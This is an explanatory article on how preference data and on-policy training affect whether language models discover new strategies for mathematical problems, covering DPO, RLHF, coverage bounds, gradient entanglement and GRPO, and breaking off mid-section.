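# Fixed preference data, on-policy training and the search for new solution strategies in mathematical reasoning

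## How models learn from preferences, and what counts as a new strategy

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to make its answers more useful or more often correct. Much post-training relies on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In mathematics, the prompt is a problem and the answers are written solutions. Developers can take the comparisons from a fixed collection, or they can judge new solutions that the model writes during training. Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters for discovery, meaning whether training can lead a model to ways of solving problems that it did not already use.

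### The model as a policy

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a whole response is the probability of that response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $T$ the length of the response. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to those actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the whole response as a trajectory. A rollout is a complete response that the model samples during training.

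A model might try to solve a mathematics problem with one of three strategies. It uses strategy A with probability 0.70, and A is never correct. It uses strategy B with probability 0.2999, and B is correct half the time. It uses strategy C with probability 0.0001, and C is always correct. The model before the training being studied is called the starting model here, though many papers call it the "base model". It solves the problem in about 15% of its attempts, and nearly all of the correct ones use B. Using B every time would raise the success rate to 50%, but reaching 100% would require using C every time.

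A strategy in this sense is a route to the answer that many different texts can share. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built a task in which each problem lists arithmetic operations on a system of eleven relabelled numbers. The goal is to find either the result from the starting number or the starting number from the result. A forward solution works through the operations in the order listed, while a backward solution starts at the end and undoes them. Either strategy can be used for either kind of problem, but forward reasoning is better suited to finding the result and backward reasoning to finding the starting number.

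### Two routes from preferences to a trained model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one (the loser). To learn from such labels, developers need an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

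$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

The older route from pairs to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual three phases. Developers fine-tune a model on good example answers. They sample pairs of answers from it, collect people's preferences, and fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Finally they let the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximise

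$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts $x$ from a data set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ sampled from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The letters $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the parameters of the language model and the reward model. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually a copy of the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model moves probability onto responses that the reference model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that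 drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Nathan Lambert derives the result line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. Apart from a constant and a change of sign, the objective is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical.

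To apply the formula to the three strategies, suppose that training can shift probability only between strategies and that each strategy's reward is its success rate (0, 0.5 and 1).

| Policy | A | B | C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29.99% | 0.01% | 15% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.02% | 20.7% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 4.6% | 51.6% |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | under 0.01% | 12.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |

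A strong KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, while a weak one allows C to become the dominant strategy, even though the reference model uses C only once in ten thousand attempts. So a KL penalty does not by itself rule out a rare strategy. But the calculation assumes the reward of C is known, and in real training that reward has to be learned from sampled and judged responses.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do without the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

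$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity here is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. It is the same for both members of a pair, though, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss (a quantity that training makes as small as possible) on the policy itself. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

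$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ their number, so the loss is an average over the pairs. The quantity $h_\theta$ acts as a reward, measuring how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model. An update pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down, most strongly on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. As Lambert points out, the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' rewards. It can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the dispreferred response's reward falls more.

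RLHF and DPO start from the same objective but average over different responses. RLHF uses responses sampled from the current policy, so they change as the model changes. DPO uses the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, and the model generates nothing during training.

### Offline and off-policy

Papers often conflate two overlapping distinctions. Training is offline if the data set is complete before training starts and never changes, and online if new data keep arriving. Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from another model, a person or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues call the two distinctions related but not identical.

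DPO on a public collection of another model's answers is both offline and off-policy. RLHF is online and on-policy because it trains on fresh samples from the current model. A team that collects new solutions from a stronger model every week trains online but off-policy. Training can be offline and on-policy only briefly. In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs come from the reference model, which is also where training starts, so they are the model's own samples only for the first update. After that, the model changes while the pairs stay fixed. Rafailov and colleagues also expected users to reuse public data sets instead of sampling new pairs. If the model that produced such a data set is unavailable, they advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, to reduce the mismatch between that model and the reference model.

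The use of "online" varies. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert applies it to variants of DPO that sample new responses from the model being trained, which makes them on-policy as well. Whether data comes from outside or from the model itself matters for discovery. According to Zhao and colleagues, outside data can show a model behaviour that it would not reliably produce alone, whereas its own samples expose the mistakes that it actually makes. For example, a textbook solution could show the model strategy C, while its own samples could reveal repeated failures with strategy A.

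### Rewards and pass@k

Many mathematics problems have a known answer, so scores need not come from preferences. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking a solution, for example against the known answer or with a proof checker. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) write it as a function $R(x,y)$ that equals 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. This function can replace the reward model in the objective above without changing the form of the objective's solution.

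An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each step of a solution, using judgements from people or from an automatic procedure. The two can disagree because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) therefore separates final-answer error from trace error, which means mistakes in the reasoning. In its experiments, outcome feedback achieved low final-answer error with few labels, but low trace error required process feedback or something close to it. Both kinds of reward can be "verifiable", since a program can check a final answer and a proof checker can also check steps.

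To measure what lies within a model's reach, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice $p$ is unknown, and Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that plugging an observed success rate into this formula gives values that are too low on average. Their remedy is to sample $n \ge k$ solutions, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

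$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ solutions, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate holds only if the $n$ samples are independent draws from the model.

For the model with strategies A, B and C, pass@1 is 15%, pass@8 is 73% and pass@32 is 99%. Losing strategy C would barely change these figures; pass@8 would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A high pass@k means that the model can reach some correct solution, but it doesn't measure how many strategies the model has.

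### When a strategy is new

A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite response therefore has some positive probability, as Wu and colleagues note, unless the sampling rules cut off unlikely tokens. So the claim that a model "cannot discover" a strategy has to mean that it cannot do so within any feasible number of samples. If a strategy has probability $s$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$, which is tiny when $s$ is far below $1/n$.

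The chance of finding strategy C depends heavily on the sampling budget. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained with eight samples per problem at a time, and a batch of eight has a 0.08% chance of containing C. Wu and colleagues used up to 16,384 samples per question in some evaluations, and that many samples would have an 81% chance of containing C.

Zhao and colleagues formalize this as the effective support of a policy, the set of situations and next tokens that occur in its responses with at least some small frequency $\epsilon$. Wu and colleagues apply a threshold to whole questions, counting a question as accessible if the model's chance of a verified success exceeds $\epsilon$. The two definitions can give different results. The example problem is accessible through B regardless of C, so discovering C would not change a count of accessible questions, but it could change a measure on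 single steps.

Strategies can be new to different degrees. The least novel are those that the starting model already samples, but rarely, as with C. Training only has to make them more frequent, which many papers call sharpening.

A more novel kind of strategy combines familiar steps in a new way. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a skill as the ability to work out what a given function does to a string of characters. Its test of novelty is whether a model that has learned two functions $f$ and $g$ separately can compute $g(f(x))$, a composition it has not seen. In a more familiar example from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematical tests, a model practises finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and factoring polynomials, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

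The most novel solutions contain a step that the starting model practically never takes. Probabilities multiply, so if a proof needs four such steps in a row and each has a chance of one in a thousand, the whole proof has a chance of one in a trillion, and even a billion samples would probably not contain it. Sun and colleagues have a similar category, which they call transformative. One of their problems is to count the words of length $n$ over three letters when only $n-1$ copies of each letter are available. The training problems reward listing cases, but here it is quicker to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that use a single letter throughout. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, similarly distinguishes reasoning that keeps the current rules from reasoning that changes them. However, these categories describe how solutions depart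 from the practice problems or the current rules, rather than their probability under the starting model. A model's original training text may well have included count-and-subtract, in which case the model would use the trick rarely rather than practically never.

The dispute over whether training produces new strategies is partly about whether new combinations of known steps count. Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify chaining known steps as improving an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call the composition of two known functions a genuinely new skill. In one experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model both forward and backward reasoning, and it then chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward taught it to choose the one that suited each problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one kind of reasoning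 levelled off at about 60% (forward) and 50% (backward), and no new pattern of reasoning appeared. This result comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one artificial task, so it does not establish a general limit.

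## The view that fixed preference data cannot lead to new strategies

The argument against fixed preference data is that a stored pair carries information only about its two responses, so training gives no dependable signal about a strategy that appears in no pair. The pairs also never change, so a model that has improved by learning from them cannot use its improvement to obtain better ones. The argument does not rule out learning from solutions by a person or a stronger model, which may contain strategies that the starting model lacks.

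### What a pair determines

The margin in DPO's loss, which is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, can be rearranged as follows:

$$h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The second term is a constant, so training can lower the loss only by changing the ratio of the two probabilities. Halving both probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. Many pairs on the same prompt can fix all the ratios among the stored responses, but not their total probability, and therefore not how much probability remains for responses outside the data.

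In the example problem, strategy C always works, but the starting model uses it only once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose a team samples 16 solutions from this model and stores comparisons between them. About 11 will use A and 5 will use B. The chance that at least one uses C is $1-0.9999^{16}$, or 0.16%. The team would need about 6,900 samples for a 50% chance of seeing C at least once.

Suppose also that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each strategy's success rate as its reward, and that there are enough labels for DPO to learn the difference between A and B exactly. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when B is 64 times as probable as A. The KL-regularised optimum has this ratio and gives C a probability of 4.6%, but every row of the following table has the same ratio and therefore the same loss.

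| Strategy missing from the data | A | B | Success rate if the missing strategy is C | Success rate if the missing strategy never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 4.6% | 1.5% | 93.9% | 51.6% | 46.9% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 49.2% | 74.6% | 24.6% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 94.9% | 4.9% |

How the updates affect responses outside the data determines which row of the table training ends on. In the simplest case, the model is a softmax over one independent score per strategy. Each update then raises B's score, lowers A's by the same amount and does not change C's. C's probability changes only because the three probabilities must add up to one. It first rises slightly, from 0.010% to 0.011%, and then falls to about 0.003%, which is the first row of the table. The probability of a useless strategy that also started at 0.010% would change in exactly the same way.

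A real language model uses the same parameters to produce every response, so its scores are not independent. An update on A and B can also raise or lower the score of C. This generalisation could help or hurt, and the data contain no label that would correct a mistake about C.

A rare strategy is more likely to appear in a real data set because the data cover many problems. If 12,000 problems all had the same rare strategy, 16 samples for each would include about 19 solutions that use it, and training on those could make the strategy more common on other problems too. However, the filter usually applied to the data tends to remove problems that need a rare strategy. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight solutions to each of about 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and discarded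 every problem whose eight answers were all correct or all wrong, because such a problem gives no contrast to learn from. A problem that only C can solve would have a 0.08% chance of passing this filter. Online methods often apply the same filter, but they can sample the problem again later with a changed model.

### Why improvement does not build on itself

The strength of the update from a single pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. This factor is 0.5 when the margin is zero, about 0.05 at a margin of three and 0.002 at a margin of six, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the update.

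Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, call such pairs saturated. They scored 4,134 pairs of mathematical solutions by how strong a correction each would give relative to how unstable the update would be. The ranking changed as the model changed, with a rank correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints. Their method, SAGE, therefore rescores stored pairs during training and updates only on the most useful ones. It achieved higher accuracy than training on all the pairs, so ordinary offline training wastes some of the information in its data. But SAGE generates no new responses and cannot add information that the pairs lack.

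Training repeatedly on the same preference pairs soon stops helping. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trained a model with DPO on pairs from MATH. During the second pass through the data, the model already ordered every training pair correctly, and they interpret this as overfitting.

If generalisation happened to lift C to 4.6%, sixteen new samples from the model would contain C with a probability of 53%, and checking the answers would reveal that C works. Another round of training could then make C more common still. Offline training never takes those samples, so the gain would go unnoticed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, express this limit as a worst-case lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from the starting model's samples. New sampling does not remove the first obstacle,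 though. Kim and colleagues also cite a result of Xie and colleagues that, in the worst case, online learners too must sample until a very rare best response turns up.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn the problem of missing responses into theorems. They measure how well the reference model covers another policy by the largest value of the ratio

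$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses. A large value means that the policy relies on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Global coverage requires one finite bound, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, that holds for every possible policy. Since a policy can give all its probability to a single response, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least one divided by the probability of the rarest response. In the running example it is 10,000, because of C. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

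The theorems assume that the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference model's responses. Under this assumption, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implicit reward. The factor $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is needed because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. Giving C a reward of 0 instead of 1 adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, the bound is of the order of 100, which guarantees nothing because rewards run only from 0 to 1.

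DPO can also fail completely without global coverage. The proof uses three responses, of which the reference model can produce only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both. Their probabilities are then $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times those in the optimal policy, where they add up to one, and the remaining probability goes to $y_3$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $y_3$ receives 9.5%. Because the reference model gives $y_3$ no probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, even though the implicit reward is almost exactly right on every response in the data.

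The result shows that DPO could return this policy, but in practice it may not. A language model also gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence stays finite. The divergence can still be very large for a long response whose tokens are nearly all improbable under the reference model.

RLHF avoids the failure because it computes the KL penalty on responses from the current policy. If probability leaks to $y_3$, then $y_3$ turns up among the samples and the penalty rises. Song and colleagues need one more assumption, that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The reference model itself has a KL divergence of zero, so the policy that maximises the RLHF objective must do at least as well as the reference model. Its average reward can be higher by at most $2R'$, and it follows that

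$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Local coverage is therefore enough for RLHF. Song and colleagues say that the folklore equivalence of DPO and RLHF rests on the much stronger assumption that DPO's implicit reward is correct for every response, which no finite set of preference pairs can ensure.

The separation is clearest for responses that the reference model cannot produce at all. It can disappear for a strategy that is merely rare. With β = 0.1 and $R'$ = 1, the bound on the KL divergence is 20. A policy that always uses C has a divergence of only 9.2, so it counts as local, and the local constant is also 10,000. Song and colleagues warn that the local constant, though always finite, can be exponentially large.

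More importantly, the theorems concern avoiding bad responses outside the data, not finding good ones. In this analysis, RLHF fits its reward model to the same stored pairs that DPO uses. If those pairs contain only A and B, the model's reward for C is an extrapolation. With β = 0.1, RLHF would give C a probability of 4.6% if that reward were 1, but 0.0002% if it were 0. Online sampling can correct a wrong reward only if the new samples are scored using information from outside the stored pairs, such as a verifiable reward.

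The experiments in the same paper fit this reading. Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, the KL divergence was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries in 44.4% of comparisons with DPO and 50.5% with HyPO. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general chat data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model scored 74.9% before this training, 73.6% after DPO and 73.8% after HyPO. Controlling drift did not by itself improve mathematics here, but the test is weak because the training data were not mathematical and only the last four layers of the model changed.

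### When training can reach beyond the data

The strongest objection to the argument also comes from Song and colleagues. They show that DPO can raise the probability of a better response that appears in no pair, provided responses share features. Suppose two numbers describe each response, (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. The true reward is the first number plus ten times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_3$ the worst response, and the example would no longer work.) The data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$.

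These comparisons show that the reward of $y_2$ is 4.5 higher than that of $y_1$. Moving from $y_1$ to $y_2$ shifts half a unit from the first feature to the second, and so does moving from $y_2$ to $y_3$. A model whose reward is linear in these features must therefore assign $y_3$ a reward 4.5 higher than that of $y_2$. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and β = 1, the resulting policy gives $y_3$ a probability of about 99%. The probabilities of the stored responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both fall, which is the right outcome in this case.

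A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same result. The preference pairs covered 50 of the responses, excluding the best one, yet both DPO and an online method made the best response more probable. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that trying one response gave no information about any other. With 500 responses and preference data on half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, although their rewards were random.

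So stored pairs can sometimes lead to a strategy outside the data. In the running example, DPO could find C if C has more of whatever makes B better than A. For instance, B might use symmetry once and C use it throughout. If C depends on an idea unrelated to the difference between A and B, the pairs give no reason to favour it over a useless strategy. The simulations also use fixed features and a reward that is exactly linear in them. They show that extrapolation is possible, but they do not measure how often it finds better mathematics. The stored pairs cannot correct a model that extrapolates in a wrong direction.

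### A separate fault: correct solutions can become less probable

In mathematics, DPO training can also make the preferred solutions less probable. This weakness is a fault of optimisation, since those solutions are in the data and the model learns badly from them, but it is easy to confuse with the lack of new strategies.

One cause is that a correct solution is always labelled as better than an incorrect one, so the probability of preferring it is 1. Oh and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. DPO can therefore always lower its loss by making the incorrect solution less probable, and in the limit that solution's probability is zero for any value of β.

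Suppressing the incorrect solution can do harm because, in mathematics, it usually shares symbols, phrases and intermediate calculations with the correct one. An identical opening cancels out of DPO's loss, but after the first difference the two solutions often use similar text in slightly different contexts, and the same parameters produce both. Oh and colleagues call the resulting interference gradient entanglement.

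A short calculation shows how both probabilities can fall. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the direction in which a change of the parameters raises that quantity fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for $y_l$. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

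Suppose that $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is then 1.6. The preferred solution's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the dispreferred solution's by −2.4, in the same units. The margin grows by 1.8, so the loss falls while the correct solution becomes less probable.

The effect requires the gradients for the correct and incorrect solutions to point in similar directions, and the gradient for the incorrect solution to be larger. Oh and colleagues found both conditions in mathematics when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on film reviews with one-word labels. The updates for preferred and dispreferred responses opposed each other far more strongly on MATH than on the other two sets, and on MATH the dispreferred solutions had consistently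 larger gradients than the preferred ones.

Yan and colleagues offer a related explanation. They show that when the preferred response is n times as probable as the dispreferred one, the loss is n times as sensitive to the dispreferred response's probability as to the preferred one's. They conclude that DPO gradually comes to only suppress dispreferred responses, and that the freed probability spreads to responses outside the data. In their toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the preferred responses first gained probability and later lost it, while two responses outside the data gained.

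Shared text is a more convincing cause than the difference in sensitivity. The sensitivity argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on changes in probability, and the two sensitivities are always equal when measured in log-probability. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for single tokens are similar in size.

Their experiments with real models also gave mixed results. They trained Baichuan2-33B on four kinds of solution pairs for MATH problems, which differed in whether the preferred and rejected solutions came from the model itself or from elsewhere. The preferred solutions became less probable when both solutions were the model's own, and more probable in the other three cases. The fall was about 0.003 per token in log-probability, which would roughly halve the probability of a 300-token solution. Yet training on the model's own pairs gave the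 best result on the MATH test, with fully correct solutions to 29.9% of the problems, compared with 25.7% before training and 28.2% to 29.2% for the other kinds of pairs. A model can therefore improve at mathematics even when the preferred solutions become modestly less probable.

A prolonged fall in the probability of stored solutions is more harmful than a brief one. Oh and colleagues studied Off-RL, a simple offline method that is meant to raise the probability of correct stored solutions and lower that of incorrect ones. In long training runs, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions kept falling, and accuracy on 500 MATH problems dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps.

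### Why the remedies do not supply missing strategies

Several remedies keep the preferred solution from losing probability. Reasoning Preference Optimization (RPO) adds a term to DPO's loss that rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred solution. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty whenever the preferred solution becomes less probable than under the reference model. Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller β for the dispreferred response than for the preferred one. Flex-DPO raised the share of fully correct solutions on their MATH test from 29.9% to 30.1%, a gain within the sampling error of a 2,000-problem test.

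Future Policy Approximation (FPA), the method of Oh and colleagues, acts on the size of the updates. Off-RL already multiplies each solution's gradient by its average token probability (the geometric mean), so it pushes less hard against an incorrect solution once that solution has become improbable. By then, text that it shares with correct solutions may already have suffered. FPA uses a forecast of the probability instead. It takes the change in the model's internal scores since the start of training and extends it further in the same direction:

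$$\hat h = h_\theta + \lambda\,(h_\theta - h_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores that the current model and the reference model give to the possible next tokens, before the softmax function, and λ sets how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of one is 80% in the reference model and 70% in the current model. With λ = 2 the forecast is 44%, so FPA acts early to weaken the updates that lower this token's probability. The forecasts were good in the one run where Oh and colleagues checked them. The model at 5,000 steps had a KL divergence of 12.69 from the model at 20,000 steps, while the forecast made from it with λ = 2 had a divergence of 0.67.

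The table gives the average percentage of correct single attempts on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| RPO | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPOP | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA had the best average for all three models. RPO and DPOP, which protect the preferred solution directly, did worse than plain DPO on two of the three. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Oh and colleagues also applied the forecast to incorrect solutions alone, which gave an average of 47.9%, better than Off-RL. When they applied it to correct solutions alone, the model collapsed and averaged 18.6%. This supports their view that the damage comes mainly from pushing too hard against incorrect solutions.

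FPA also made offline training competitive with online training, and much faster. It reached 73% on the 500 MATH problems in about three hours, including one hour to generate the data, while DAPO, an online method with verifiable rewards, took about 17 hours to reach a similar level. Some of the apparent disadvantage of fixed data may therefore come from poor optimisation, which better offline methods can fix.

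None of these remedies gives the model evidence about a strategy outside the data. Flex-DPO and FPA change how strongly each stored solution affects the parameters, and FPA never samples from the model it forecasts. RPO's extra term can even make a missing strategy rarer, because it rewards a higher probability for the preferred solutions, whereas DPO's loss does not fix the total probability of the stored solutions. In the running example, the extra term favours the policies that use B almost every time and almost never use C.

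Better scores on single attempts also do not show whether a model has found new strategies. On the example problem, a model that came to use only B would gain 35 percentage points, more than any gain in the table, even though it had lost C.

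## The view that a model should learn from its own current samples

Supporters of on-policy training change where the data come from as well as how the loss weights them. Each update can then build on the last, because a better model writes better solutions to train on.

### One cycle of training

On-policy RLHF repeats a cycle of four steps. For the problem with strategies A, B and C, they look like this:

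1. The current model writes several solutions, most of them with A and the rest with B.
2. The reward model scores each solution. If it is accurate, B scores higher on average.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline, an estimate of the model's average score. It makes solutions above the baseline more probable and solutions below it less probable, while the KL penalty limits drift from the reference model.
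4. The updated model writes new solutions, slightly more of them with B, and the cycle starts again.

A solution's advantage is its score minus the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RLHF algorithm, gets the baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far.

One argument for sampling repeatedly is that a language model continues its own earlier text. Zhao and colleagues point out that a small change in one choice can send a long solution in a very different direction, towards partial solutions the model seldom reached before. Stored responses may contain nothing similar, but fresh samples do, so the scores apply to what the model now writes.

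Fresh samples also expose bad responses that an update has accidentally made more common. Training on a fixed data set cannot correct a useless strategy that appears in none of its pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) argues that on-policy sampling eases this problem. If such a strategy rose to half of the probability, it would appear in about half of the next samples, and training would make it less likely. A good strategy that is still rare benefits much less, because training can't reinforce it until it is sampled.

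Online DPO runs the same cycle with DPO's simpler loss. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the current model writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, the model takes a DPO step on it, and then it writes new responses. Unlike offline DPO, this requires a reward model during training, but it doesn't require PPO's value model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) also describes online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two responses and another language model picks the better one. The method uses a language model as the judge because asking people at every iteration would cost too much.

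### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the samples themselves. The model writes a group of $G$ solutions to one problem, and they receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that a group of eight solutions contains five that use A and three that use B, and that only one of them, a B solution, is correct. If a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The correct solution has an advantage of +2.65 and each incorrect one −0.38. The three B solutions together have +1.89 and the five A solutions −1.89, so the update favours B even though B failed twice and succeeded once. If all eight rewards are equal, as when no solution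 is correct, every advantage is zero.

The algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise

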